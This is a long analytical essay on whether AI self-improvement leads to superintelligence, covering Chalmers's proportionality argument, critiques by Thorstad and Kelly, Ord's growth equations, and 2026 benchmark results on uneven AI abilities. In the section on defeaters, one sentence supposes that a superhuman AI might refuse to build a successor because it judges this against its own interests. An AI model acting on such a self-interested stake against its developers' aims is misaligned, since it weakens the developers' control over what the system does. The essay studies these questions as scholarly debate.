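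About 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, most often by misjudging a position or direction, or by miscounting objects. People found the visual questions easiest (84% correct) and the mathematical and algorithmic ones hardest (76%). The models showed the opposite pattern, scoring 83% on vision and 98% on mathematics. Across 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. The human figures cover a larger set of candidate questions than the model figures, so only the order of the categories is comparable.

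A single scale based on what people find difficult would therefore put AI in the wrong place, which supports Kevin Kelly's claim that intelligence has many dimensions. It doesn't support his claim that comparisons are meaningless, because comparisons within each category are still clear.

AI models also rank differently from one ability to another. *HumanSightBench* (2026) divides visual perception into 21 abilities. GPT-6 Astra ranks first outright in 11 of them, Qwen-3.8-Max in five and Seed-Evolving in two, with ties for first in the other three.

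*Humanity's First Exam* also has some bearing on whether a gain in one capacity carries over to another. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon did more reasoning before answering, its consistent score rose by 42 percentage points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but by only 3 on visual ones. Between Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.2, however, the consistent score rose from 71% to 83% in mathematics and from 31% to 62% in vision. So an ability that extra reasoning barely improves can still improve quickly from one model to the next. Anthropic may have worked on vision separately, in which case the two gains are evidence only that developers can fix a weakness, not that the capacities are linked.

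A weakness in open-ended research would matter much more for an intelligence explosion than miscounting mugs, which probably matters little. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. They point out that most evaluations of progress towards recursive self-improvement use the verifiable kind. In their own first trials, frontier AI agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. If that gap persisted, programming ability could keep growing while scientific ability lagged, much as in the lower rows of the table above. Results from one generation of agents can't show that the gap will persist, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the trials as models improve.

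Ease of checking doesn't explain all of the unevenness. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports OpenAI figures showing that agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and succeed at 79% of checks on training runs, but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. Code is usually easier to check than research, so some of the weak spots must have other causes.

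### The same progress on different scales

So far the comparisons have only required an order. Growth rates require distances, and these depend on the scale. Chess is the clearest case because its scales have an exact relationship. As Ord explains, an Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of a player's strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. Chess programs gained about 50 points a year, so against an opponent who started level and never improved, a program would progress like this:

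| Years | 0 | 8 | 16 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead in Elo points | 0 | 400 | 800 | 1,200 |
| Odds of winning | 1 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 |
| Expected score | 50% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |

The three rows describe the same games, but progress is linear in Elo points, exponential in the odds, and slows almost to zero in the expected score.

This matters for one of Thorstad's arguments against the intelligence explosion. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues of computer chess, computer Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. Thorstad concludes that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it, so exponential growth in intelligence would require even faster growth in computing power. He also points out that the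 best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which many people will find implausible.

Ord's analysis weakens the claim that performance grows "linearly". Progress in chess and Go looks linear because researchers report it in Elo points, and someone who reported the odds of winning could call the same progress exponential. Thorstad invites his opponents to supply measures that grow exponentially, and they can now offer METR's time horizon as well as the odds of winning. The 33 million figure has a similar problem, since it sounds absurd only if we already have some idea of what "twice as intelligent" means.

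However, Thorstad also requires anyone who claims enormous growth in intelligence to say what they are measuring, and then to show that growth in that quantity brings proportionate growth in the ability to design AI. Changing the scale doesn't meet this requirement. Calling chess progress exponential doesn't make a chess program any better at designing its successor, or reduce the computing needed for further progress. If each further 400 points takes a thousand times as much computing, that is an obstacle whichever scale we use.

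Chalmers acknowledges that if his argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for a rescaled one, such as a logarithmic one. In the programming example, the scores of 100, 110 and 121 rise by 10% each time. Their logarithms are 2, 2.041 and 2.083, and the percentage gains shrink with every round, so programming ability no longer counts as self-amplifying. Rescaling does not change what the machines can do, so the argument needs only one suitable scale, provided that a very high score on it amounts to what people would ordinarily call far greater ability. Loose tracking is more robust because taking logarithms does not affect it.

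Ord calls two measures *similar* if, whenever either grows without bound, the other does too. Elo points and odds are similar in this sense. If one passed every finite level before some date, the other would too, so the choice between them can't create or remove a singularity.

Some measures are not similar, and Ord's example is reliability. Suppose an AI does one task after another and we record the average number of tasks between failures. At 99% reliability it fails about once in 100 tasks, and at 99.9% about once in 1,000. If it reaches 100%, it never fails, and the number of tasks between failures is infinite. A graph of this measure would become vertical, while a graph of reliability would rise gradually to 100% and stop. The equivalent in physics is a coordinate singularity, which comes from the way physicists describe a system and disappears when they describe it differently.

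Ord says METR's time horizon is somewhat like a time between failures. An AI with an infinite time horizon could do the kinds of tasks in the test with perfect reliability at any length. It might still be poor at learning from experience or at creative work, and another AI might solve much harder problems with far less computing. Ord gives a similar warning about computational efficiency. Even with unlimited computing power, today's methods might reach a plateau in fields where nobody can automatically check the quality of an answer. In that case, gains in efficiency would raise other abilities only up to a limit, the same possibility that arises with programming ability.

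A milder form of the same effect appears in *Humanity's First Exam*, where Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points on consistent success. The smaller gap is the better measure for someone who can check each answer and try again, and the larger gap is better for someone who needs a long chain of correct steps.

### What each conclusion needs

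The claim that superhuman AI will exist means that an AI, or several working together, will outperform the best people at nearly all the tasks on a reasonable list. Each task can have its own measure of performance, so the claim doesn't require a common scale. It also doesn't require abilities to be linked, because developers could improve them one after another, even if improving one never improved the others.

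The same is true of the claim that it will exist soon, except that forecasters usually extrapolate a trend, which requires a scale. Past progress on that scale must have been regular, and forecasters must be able to locate the human level on it, but it need not be the one true scale of intelligence. Uneven ability is a practical problem here because the date depends on the slowest ability that the definition requires, so the index or time horizon they choose must not leave out abilities that lag behind.

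Anyone who claims that superintelligence will follow quickly has to say what "far beyond" human ability means. The definition doesn't require a single quantity, because it can list feats instead. Google DeepMind's definition, for example, compares superintelligence with tens of thousands of experts working for ten years. But any argument that relies on machines designing better machines needs more than a loose link between abilities. Whatever ability improves itself must also bring the other abilities, or the means of building them, at a useful rate. The evidence from 2026 doesn't settle how strong this link is, and a weak link would undermine the argument most in open-ended research.

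Finally, the claim that capability will grow without limit needs a measure that can't reach infinity merely because an AI has stopped making mistakes. With such a measure, the claim could be true of a single capacity. Extending it to science, or to intellectual work in general, again requires a link between that capacity and the broader work, though a loose one is enough.

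## Chalmers's argument from better designers to superintelligence

The example in which programming ability rises from 100 to 110 to 121 depends on one supposition: programmers who are 10% better can build a system that is 10% better. Chalmers's original argument makes the same supposition about intelligence. Chalmers states the argument in three premises:

1. There will be human-level AI before long.
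2. If there is human-level AI, there will be superhuman AI soon after.
3. If there is superhuman AI, there will be superintelligence soon after.

Each premise includes the qualification "absent defeaters" and has its own support. Only the last premise relies on the assumption about better designers, so someone who rejects that assumption can still expect superhuman AI.

### From people to human-level AI

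Chalmers argues for human-level AI from brain emulation and from evolution. The emulation argument is that every organ seems to be a machine, meaning a system of parts that obey laws, and people are steadily getting better at simulating such systems. The physicist Roger Penrose objects that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that AI doesn't have to be an ordinary computer, so if brains use such processes, an artificial system could use them too. Other philosophers object that an emulation might behave intelligently without understanding anything, but Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone. A final objection is that something nonphysical affects the brain and that nobody could emulate it. Chalmers sees little evidence for this but doesn't consider the matter entirely settled.

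In a 2012 reply to his commentators, Chalmers made emulation the main argument and gave evolution a secondary role. One reason was a point by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom about observers. Suppose intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion. The beings who wonder how hard it is to evolve intelligence will all live on those rare planets, so the fact that it evolved here is weak evidence that the process is easy to repeat. (Chalmers thinks that the separate evolution of intelligence in octopuses is better evidence.)

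The emulation argument gives much stronger support to the claim that human-level AI will eventually exist than to the claim that it will exist soon. In a "seat-of-the-pants" estimate, Chalmers allowed the rest of this century for simulating brain cells and their connections, another century for any remaining structure, and a third century for the body and its surroundings.

### From human-level to superhuman AI

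The next step depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. If human-level AI comes from an extendible method, superhuman AI follows almost by definition. But it is not yet known whether human-level AI will come from such a method.

Some methods of creating human-level intelligence can't be improved to create greater intelligence. Biological reproduction is one, since, as Chalmers remarks, better sex doesn't produce cleverer babies. Similarly, a more accurate brain emulation is only a more faithful copy of the same mind. So the emulation argument, which Chalmers relies on most for human-level AI, does not lead to superhuman AI by itself. He answers that emulations would help people find a method that does. Researchers could run them on faster hardware or in large groups, modify them, and learn from them how thinking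 works.

Machine learning fits the premise better. Chalmers expected that if it produced human-level AI, people would soon be able to improve the learning algorithm and extend the learning process. Developers of today's AI already do both. Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware improves about 1.5-fold a year, that spending on it grows 2.5-fold, and that algorithms need about a third as much computation each year for the same result. Together, these increase effective computing power roughly tenfold a year. They also report broad agreement that today's methods need additions, such as the ability to keep learning after training, before they reach human level. The method that reaches human level may therefore differ from today's, but it would probably be extendible too.

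Current models might stay near the human level because they learn largely from human writing. However, AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself rather than from human games, surpassed human players. The concern is more serious for work where success is harder to determine than in a game.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended forever. Chalmers replies that a small extension is enough for superhuman AI. He doesn't expect any single method to lead to superintelligence, because more intelligent systems should find new methods.

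### From superhuman AI to superintelligence

Good's reasoning suggests that each machine in a series will be better than the last. To show that the series reaches superintelligence, Chalmers also needs the improvements to be large enough. He gets this from the *proportionality thesis* that whenever intelligence rises, the ability to design intelligent systems rises at least in proportion.

Call the creator of the first superhuman AI AI₀, whether that is a person or a machine, and call the superhuman AI itself AI₁. Let δ (delta) be the ratio of their intelligence, for example 1.1 if AI₁ is 10% more intelligent. The argument then runs as follows:

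1. AI₁ is δ times as intelligent as AI₀. By the proportionality thesis, the best system that AI₁ can design is at least δ times as intelligent as the best that AI₀ could design.
2. AI₀ designed AI₁, so the best that AI₀ could design was at least as intelligent as AI₁. AI₁ can therefore design a system at least δ times as intelligent as itself.
3. Unless something prevents it, AI₁ builds this system, AI₂. The same reasoning then applies to AI₂, and to every later system.

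After n generations, intelligence is at least δⁿ times its starting value. Chalmers suggests a hundredfold increase as an example of what superintelligence might require, on a scale where that is an enormous difference in ability. With gains of 10% per generation, intelligence passes that level by the 49th generation.

The AI researcher Toby Walsh objects that people who make arguments of this kind confuse the intelligence to do a task with the capability to improve that intelligence. Yampolskiy (2017) quotes the objection in *The Singularity May Be Near*. Walsh cites Chalmers's remark about extending machine learning, but the objection doesn't apply to that remark, because in that passage people do the improving. It is relevant to the proportionality thesis, where Chalmers claims the link between the two abilities that Walsh doubts. But Chalmers states that link as an assumption, so he isn't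 confusing the two.

A parody of the argument shows why the proportionality thesis needs separate support. At a discussion in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience pointed out that teachers also teach teachers. A "superteacher" could therefore train even better teachers, who could train better ones still, leading to a teaching explosion. Chalmers suspects that the thesis is false of teaching. A teacher who is 10% better doesn't necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the capacity of the human brain may limit what any pupil can learn. A defender of the original argument can answer that AI designers, unlike teachers, can redesign the pupil, but this removes only one of the causes of diminishing returns.

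### How long the generations take

The induction leads to superintelligence but doesn't establish when it would arrive. Forty-nine generations take 49 years if each lasts a year, and about four years if each lasts a month.

The economist Robin Hanson complained that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be significant, since rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually produce superintelligence anyway. Chalmers replied that Hanson had ignored the timing. At three IQ points per decade, people would gain 90 points in 300 years, which might make them superhuman by today's standards but nowhere near superintelligent.

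Chalmers expects superintelligence "soon after" superhuman AI because machines run on faster hardware. In his most dramatic example, each machine needs two years of its own working time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. The generations then follow Solomonoff's schedule of two years, one year, six months and so on, which ends within four years. The first seven generations take up all but the last eleven days and don't quite double intelligence, so all further growth happens in those eleven days.

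Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can shrink towards zero like this, because each kind of improvement probably takes some minimum amount of time. But a quick route to superintelligence doesn't require them to. If the generations in Chalmers's example get shorter until they last a month and then stay that length, 49 of them take about seven and a half years.

### What "absent defeaters" sets aside

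Defeaters are failures to use a capacity. Chalmers divides them into situational ones, such as a disaster or a shortage of resources, and motivational ones, such as a decision not to build better AI. If a machine tried to build a significantly better successor but wasn't clever enough to succeed, that failure would refute the argument, because the proviso doesn't cover it.

Resource shortages are hard to classify, and Chalmers admits that the line is blurry. Suppose the twentieth machine needs more electricity to design its successor than the whole world generates. One could say that the machine has the ability but lacks the electricity, in which case the argument survives, or that it simply can't design a successor. The choice makes no difference to a forecast, because superintelligence doesn't arrive in either case.

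Someone can therefore accept the whole argument and still doubt that superintelligence will exist. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely obstacles. A superhuman AI might itself refuse to build a successor, either because its designers made it that way or because it concludes that a successor would not be in its interests.

### Three ways the thesis could fail

Chalmers calls an obstacle *structural* if it would stop the self-improvement itself, and he describes three that overlap. People may already be at or near the upper limit of intelligence. Higher levels may exist but be out of reach, because human intelligence isn't enough to build anything more intelligent (a failure of takeoff). Or the gains may shrink from one generation to the next (diminishing returns). The proviso covers neither these obstacles nor correlation obstacles, where other abilities fail to keep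 up with the one that improves itself.

Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped just short of the upper limit of intelligence. He relies on his arguments for human-level and superhuman AI to answer the objection that takeoff might fail. Progress might also stall at a design that every small change would make worse, even though better designs exist. Chalmers considers this less likely because intelligence can vary in so many ways, and because a designer who sees a promising but very different design can switch to it directly, which evolution can't.

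Chalmers thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious of the three obstacles. In his example, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. The product 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … approaches a limit of about 1.21. If the series starts from the most capable human, every machine in it is superhuman, but none is more than about 21% better than that person. Diminishing returns of this kind would therefore prevent the series from reaching superintelligence, but they don't undermine the claim that superhuman AI will exist.

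McDermott made the same point as a logical objection, saying that the argument is unsound because a series of ever smaller increases can reach a limit. Chalmers answered that he had defined each step as an increase of at least δ, which rules out steps that shrink towards zero. This answers the logical objection, but the argument then depends entirely on the premise that there will always be another step of that size. Chalmers accepts that critics can question that premise, and he was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators concentrated on the proportionality thesis behind it.

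Shrinking gains can still add up to an unlimited total. Ord's analysis covers series in which the nth round adds an amount proportional to 1/n, and their totals eventually pass any given level. If the percentage gains followed this pattern (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), intelligence would have no ceiling, but a hundredfold increase would take about 60 billion billion generations. Whether superintelligence arrives in a reasonable time therefore depends on how fast the gains shrink.

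### How much of the thesis the argument needs

The proportionality thesis as first stated covers all systems, all sizes of improvement and an endless series of generations. Chalmers shows that a much weaker thesis is enough for the argument.

First, the thesis need only hold for one class of systems, so finding a type of AI that can't improve itself doesn't refute this version. If brain emulations soon stopped improving but learning systems did not, the learning systems would be enough. People must be able to build a superhuman system of that class, and each system in the class must be able to build a better one that also belongs to it.

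Second, the thesis only needs to hold for one size of step. If a 10% gain in intelligence always brings a 10% gain in what a system can design, it doesn't matter whether the same is true of gains of 1% or 50%.

Third, as with Good's argument, a finite number of generations is enough if the steps together amount to superintelligence. A hundredfold increase over 100 generations, for example, requires a gain of about 4.7% in each.

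Even this finite version asks for more than the conclusion requires, because it fixes a minimum size for every step. Suppose that the first gain is 10% and that each later gain is a constant fraction of the one before:

| Each gain as a share of the previous one | Total gain in the long run | Generations until a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | no limit | 49 |
| 99% | about 17,000-fold | 65 |
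| 98% | about 130-fold | 144 |
| 95% | 7-fold | never |
| 90% | 2.7-fold | never |
| 50% | 1.21-fold | never |

In the rows for 99% and 98%, returns diminish in every generation and total growth has a ceiling, yet the series still reaches superintelligence. A critic therefore has to show that returns diminish quickly enough to keep total growth below the required level. With these numbers, the threshold is just below 98%. The real threshold depends on the size of the first gain and on how far above people superintelligence is.

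The same table also shows that a slight weakening of returns, repeated often enough, defeats the argument. If each gain is 95% of the last, the gains begin at 10%, 9.5% and 9%, which looks almost like steady growth, but intelligence levels off at seven times the human level.

### Thorstad's objections to the Turing example

Chalmers offers little evidence for the thesis. He says that a 10% increase in abilities related to intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs, which would make the next increase well over 10%. He also observes that people differ relatively little in their ability to design things but enormously in what they produce. For example, Alan Turing designed a computer, whereas an average person would have designed "nothing of importance".

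Thorstad thinks the remark about breakthroughs restates the thesis, which leaves the Turing example as the only evidence. He has two objections to that example.

One problem is that the example covers only a single moment, and a very favourable one, because nobody had yet used up the easy discoveries at the start of computing. Sceptics can agree that the thesis held in Turing's day, but they deny that it will keep holding through a long process of self-improvement.

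The finite version of the thesis partly escapes this objection because it doesn't extend to an indefinite future. Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. But 49 generations and a hundredfold increase go further than that. The Turing example covers one generation at most, so the finite version still needs evidence for the rest, though less than the unrestricted thesis does.

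Better local evidence might not settle the matter either. Ord shows that returns measured over a finite period can't reveal whether growth will become infinite, because later returns can always make up for earlier ones. The finite version concerns only a limited stretch, so early measurements should tell us more. Even so, two of the series in the table are hard to tell apart at first. After ten generations, intelligence has grown 2.2-fold if each gain is 95% of the last, and 2.4-fold if it is 98%. Yet the first series levels off at seven times the starting level, while the second passes a hundred times. Since measurements of intelligence are rough, as Ord notes, researchers could easily mistake one series for the other, which is a problem for confident sceptics as much as for confident believers.

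Thorstad also objects that Chalmers conflates intelligence with design ability. The thesis is that more intelligent systems are better designers, but in the example a better designer, Turing, produced a better system. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, and they did not design computers.

Chalmers can avoid the slide by replacing intelligence with design ability throughout, much as he does when he restates the argument in terms of a self-amplifying capacity. Thorstad answers that the Turing example then fails, because it isn't obvious that the machines Turing designed could design anything, or that Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person. His achievements suggest that he was far better.

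Restricting the thesis to one class of AI systems, such as learning systems, solves part of this problem, because clever people who couldn't design computers are then not counterexamples. But the restriction also excludes Turing, so his example gives almost no reason to believe the weaker thesis, though it is coherent and could well be true. Better evidence would come from AI systems that measurably improve the design of other AI systems, and whose successors are better at the same work.

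Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) defend rapid progress more broadly in *Rebooting the Singularity*. They answer recent philosophical critics by separating a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version is much better supported and nearly as worrying for AI safety. Chalmers's restrictions have a similar effect, because objections to endless growth no longer apply to the claim that matters.

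### If the gains in intelligence run out

Superintelligence might be possible even if the proportionality thesis is false. Chalmers treats speed as separate from intelligence, so a machine that thinks faster but no better doesn't count as a step in the induction. In his 2012 reply, though, he uses speed and numbers as a fallback. He thinks a being that could do in one second what the Manhattan Project did with hundreds of geniuses in five years would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs, even if its individual thoughts were no better than the geniuses'.

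That example requires an enormous speedup, since five years contain nearly 160 million seconds. Genewein and colleagues consider a similar possibility, in which millions or billions of human-level systems each run orders of magnitude faster than today. They find it hard to deny that the whole would be superintelligent, even if no individual system were above human level.

This route replaces the assumption about better designers with the assumption that the work of many copies adds up. A commenter on Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's work doubted this because copies are identical, while each new human researcher brings different ideas and training. One of the two researchers replied that the copies could retrain and develop new ideas, and that a company that keeps hiring humans has to accept less and less talented ones. The commenter granted that a few copies of an excellent engineer would help,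 but expected diminishing returns after that because a company staffed only by her copies would share all her blind spots. Genewein and colleagues treat the benefits of groups of near-identical AI systems as an open question. They add that even very fast digital researchers would have to wait for experimental results.

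## Whether intelligence must be able to grow without limit

In its original form, the proportionality thesis describes an endless series of ever better machines. Kevin Kelly writes on The Technium that the idea of superhuman AI, particularly the idea that it will keep improving itself, has at its core a belief that "intelligence has an infinite scale". He sees no evidence for this belief, and so no grounds for expecting an endless series. He argues that temperature, space, time and speed are all finite as far as science knows, and infers that intelligence is finite too.

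The inference is reasonable, but a finite quantity can still be very large. Nothing travels faster than light, but light is about 25 million times faster than the best sprinter, so that limit has not prevented people from building machines that outrun them. Kelly himself lists 26 possible minds that would be superior to ours in some respect. One of them can make a greater mind "but no more", and another can make a greater mind that makes a greater one still. A chain of such minds might lead to superintelligence even if every mind in it were finite.

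### Who believes in an infinite scale

Ed Felten replied to Kelly on the Princeton CITP blog that superintelligence does not have to be "without limit". Another reply to Kelly, the blog post *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, accepts that no agent could solve every conceivable problem, because elementary logic rules that out, and that there is little evidence for exponential self-improvement. But it argues that AI could become a serious threat by outdoing people at a fairly short list of problems, and that even linear or irregular improvement could become too fast for people to follow.

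Most people who argue for an intelligence explosion also expect intelligence to have limits. Chalmers comes closest to assuming that it has none. His formal argument includes the premise that, for every number n, if there is an nth machine, there will be a significantly better one after it. Taken literally, this implies an infinite series. But before presenting the argument, he says that improvement can't go on forever if relativity and quantum mechanics are correct, and that finite energy would prevent it even in a universe that obeyed classical physics. He thinks self-improvement might push machines to the limits of what is physically possible. He uses an infinite series for convenience, and his argument also works with a finite one.

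Ray Kurzweil has estimated that the whole universe could support about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second, a finite number, though far more than the 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ he allows for a human brain. He also speculated that a civilisation able to create other universes might exceed any finite level, a possibility that Chalmers does not leave open. Ord expects something to stop the real process before it reaches any infinity in the mathematics.

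Kelly's fourth assumption therefore describes almost nobody's considered view. Infinities keep turning up in this debate because the simplest equations for self-improvement produce them.

### Equations that reach infinity

Let A be some measure of an AI's capability, and suppose that a more capable AI improves itself faster. Ord starts from an equation that recent models of self-improvement commonly use:

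dA/dt = k × Aᵖ

Here dA/dt is the speed at which capability, A, rises, k is a constant, and p determines how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. If p is 0, a more capable AI improves no faster than a less capable one, and growth is linear. If p is ½, capability eventually grows with the square of time. If p is 1, doubling capability doubles the speed of improvement, which gives exponential growth. If p is even slightly above 1, growth is hyperbolic, and capability passes every finite level before some fixed date.

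With this equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. So someone who expects the percentage growth of AI capability to keep rising would seem to be predicting something that Kelly can dismiss as physically absurd.

The dilemma comes from the choice of equation. Ord asks what happens if A is the number of AI researchers and each of them benefits slightly from having more colleagues, so that each one's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of their number. Leaving out the constant, the equation becomes:

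dA/dt = A × log A

The percentage growth rate is now log A. This rate rises without bound as A rises, so A eventually overtakes every exponential, a pattern called *super-exponential* growth. But A never becomes infinite. Log A grows at a speed equal to its own size, so its growth is exponential. It is therefore finite on every date, and so is A. Kurzweil preferred this equation to those with p above 1 because it keeps A finite.

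The equations differ in how long each doubling takes. In this table, A starts at 2 and the time units are arbitrary.

| Speed of growth | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | First ten together | All doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (exponential) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 6.9 | no finite total |
| A × log A | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 2.4 | no finite total |
| A² (hyperbolic) | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

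In both of the lower rows, each doubling takes less time than the last. But in the middle row, the doubling times shrink too slowly for their sum to be finite, so capability never reaches infinity. Ord turns this into a general test. If capability grows at a speed f(A) that is always positive, the time it takes to grow from its starting level A₀ to infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from A₀ to infinity. Growth is singular if that integral is finite.

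Few equations give growth that is faster than exponential but not singular, since A reaches a singularity even if it grows at a rate of A to the power 1.001. If AI improved continuously, these exceptions would matter little.

### Growth in rounds

In practice, improvement comes in steps, because an AI has to design its successor, and the successor has to exist before it can begin work on the next one. The generation time is how long one such round takes. Ord compares the process to the howl of a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to reach the microphone. There is no need to model steps that short, but a round of AI research can take months or years.

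If each round of improvement adds A² to capability A, then capability that starts at 1 reaches 2 after the first round, then 6, 42 and 1,806, and about 3.3 million after the fifth. After the tenth it has 209 digits. It is still finite after every round, and if all rounds take the same time, only finitely many fit into any period, so capability is finite on every date. In the continuous version, capability also starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A² per round, but it reaches infinity after the length of a single round, when the version with rounds has only reached 2. The continuous version grows so much faster because each tiny improvement immediately contributes to further improvement.

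To get singular growth in this setting, infinitely many rounds have to fit into a finite time. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth round and ΔAₙ the capability that it adds. Ord proves that growth is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … have a finite total (Σ Tₙ converges).
- The gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … have no finite total and pass every level (Σ ΔAₙ diverges to +∞).

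If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, capability has a ceiling however many rounds there are. If the generation times have a finite total and the gains do not, infinitely many rounds finish by a certain date, and capability passes every level before then.

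Two of Ord's examples show that neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies capability by 2 to the power of its current level. The total time, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … years, is infinite, so there is no singularity. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to capability. These slightly shorter rounds take about 101 years in total, but the gains have no finite total, so capability goes to infinity within that time.

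Suppose capability starts at 1 in both processes, and superintelligence requires 100. The process without a singularity reaches 100 in its third round, after less than two years, while the one with a singularity takes about 63 years. So whether growth has a singularity is a poor guide to how soon superintelligence will arrive.

Shorter doubling times also don't imply a singularity. In the example where each round adds A², the doubling time falls towards zero while the generation time never changes. Ord gives a more realistic case in which a measure of capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continued for a year, capability would grow about 310-fold. That would be an intelligence explosion by most definitions, even though capability would remain finite at all times.

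### If rounds have a minimum length

The length of a round depends on what the AI is improving. In Ord's examples, developing a successor to the most advanced way of printing chips takes decades, improving pretraining (the first and longest stage of training a model) takes months, and improving scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps) takes seconds. An AI that only redesigned its own scaffolding would probably run out of useful changes soon, because the underlying model stays the same. The slower rounds therefore still matter, which is why Ord doubts that the length of a round can approach zero.

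An early model helps to show how a minimum length would affect the date of superintelligence. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the price of computing halves every four years if the community of computer scientists stays the same size, and twice as fast if the community is twice as large. In the model, people spend a fixed sum each year on artificial computer scientists, which buys more of them as the price falls. If one year's spending at the starting price buys a tenth of the human community's capacity, the equations reach infinity after about eleven years.

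Solomonoff didn't believe in that infinity either. He took it as a sign that the equations stop being valid as the date approaches, and claimed only that capacity would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years. In his equations, the community reaches a hundred times its original size about six weeks before the infinity. That growth requires the price of computing to halve 13 times, whereas the infinity requires it to halve endlessly. He thought foreseeable technologies would allow the price to fall by several more powers of ten, which is roughly what 13 halvings amount to.

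The better-known schedule, in which computing speed doubles after 24 months, then 12, then 6 and so on, is a simplified version of this model. It is easy to add a minimum doubling time to it. A thousandfold gain in speed takes about ten doublings, and a millionfold gain about twenty.

| Shortest possible doubling | Time to a thousandfold gain | Time to a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 48 months | 48 months |
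| 1 month | 51.5 months | 61.5 months |
| 6 months | 84 months | 144 months |
| 24 months (no speed-up at all) | 240 months | 480 months |

A minimum generation time of one month removes the infinity but delays the thousandfold gain by only three and a half months. The first five doublings account for 46.5 of the original 48 months, and the minimum affects only later ones. With a minimum of six months, the gain takes seven years, which is still quick by Chalmers's standard of decades. Proving that generation times can't shrink to zero therefore only slightly weakens the claim that superintelligence will follow quickly. To weaken it much, a critic would have to show that the minimum is long, for instance because progress soon comes to depend on new chip factories.

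The schedule leaves out a good deal, including diminishing returns. Ord points out that sustaining the improvement in chips has taken more and more labour and capital, so an AI research force that is twice as fast might not halve the time to the next doubling. This objection would apply even if intelligence had no ceiling.

### Growth below a ceiling

A ceiling limits how high capability can go, and a minimum generation time limits how fast it can rise. The standard way to put a ceiling into an equation is to add a term that hardly matters at first and later takes over. For exponential growth with a ceiling at K, this gives the logistic equation:

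dA/dt = kA × (1 − A/K)

While A is far below K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. As A approaches K, the bracket approaches 0 and growth stops.

Suppose the most capable human scores 1, AI starts at the same level, and superintelligence requires a score of 100. Without a ceiling, the AI's capability would double every six months.

| Ceiling | Time until capability reaches 100 |
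|---|---|
| None | 39.9 months |
| 1,000 | 40.8 months |
| 200 | 45.8 months |
| 101 | 79.7 months |
| 1.2 | never |

A ceiling ten times higher than the required level delays superintelligence by less than a month, and a ceiling just above that level only doubles the wait. The ceiling at 1.2 rules out superintelligence, but AI would still overtake the most capable human, and it would reach 1.1 after about seven months. A limit on intelligence can therefore make almost no difference to the third conclusion or make it false, depending on where the limit is. Kelly's comparison with temperature and speed gives no estimate of where that is.

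The logistic equation describes only one way that growth can approach a ceiling. Growth might slow much earlier, or continue at nearly full speed and then stop abruptly. If it slows early, superhuman intelligence could take a long time to arrive even if the ceiling is high.

Ord combines a minimum generation time with a ceiling and gets an explosion in phases:

| Phase | What drives it | Shape of growth |
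|---|---|---|
| Human research | People do the work at a steady pace | Exponential |
| Increasing automation | AI takes over more of the work, and generation time falls towards machine speed | Super-exponential |
| Full automation | Generation time has reached its minimum, and each round adds the same percentage | Exponential, but much faster |
| Saturation | Capability approaches its ceiling, and each round adds less | Levelling off |

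He finds this course of events quite plausible, though the phases would look different if each round added something other than a constant percentage.

The schedule of shrinking doublings can show how much each phase might contribute. Suppose the shortest possible doubling takes a month and the ceiling is a million times the starting level. The super-exponential phase lasts 46.5 months and multiplies capability by 32. Monthly doublings then take over, and after another 15 months capability reaches half the ceiling, a further gain of more than 15,000-fold. The levelling off becomes clear only at that point. In this example, most of the growth comes after the growth rate has stopped rising.

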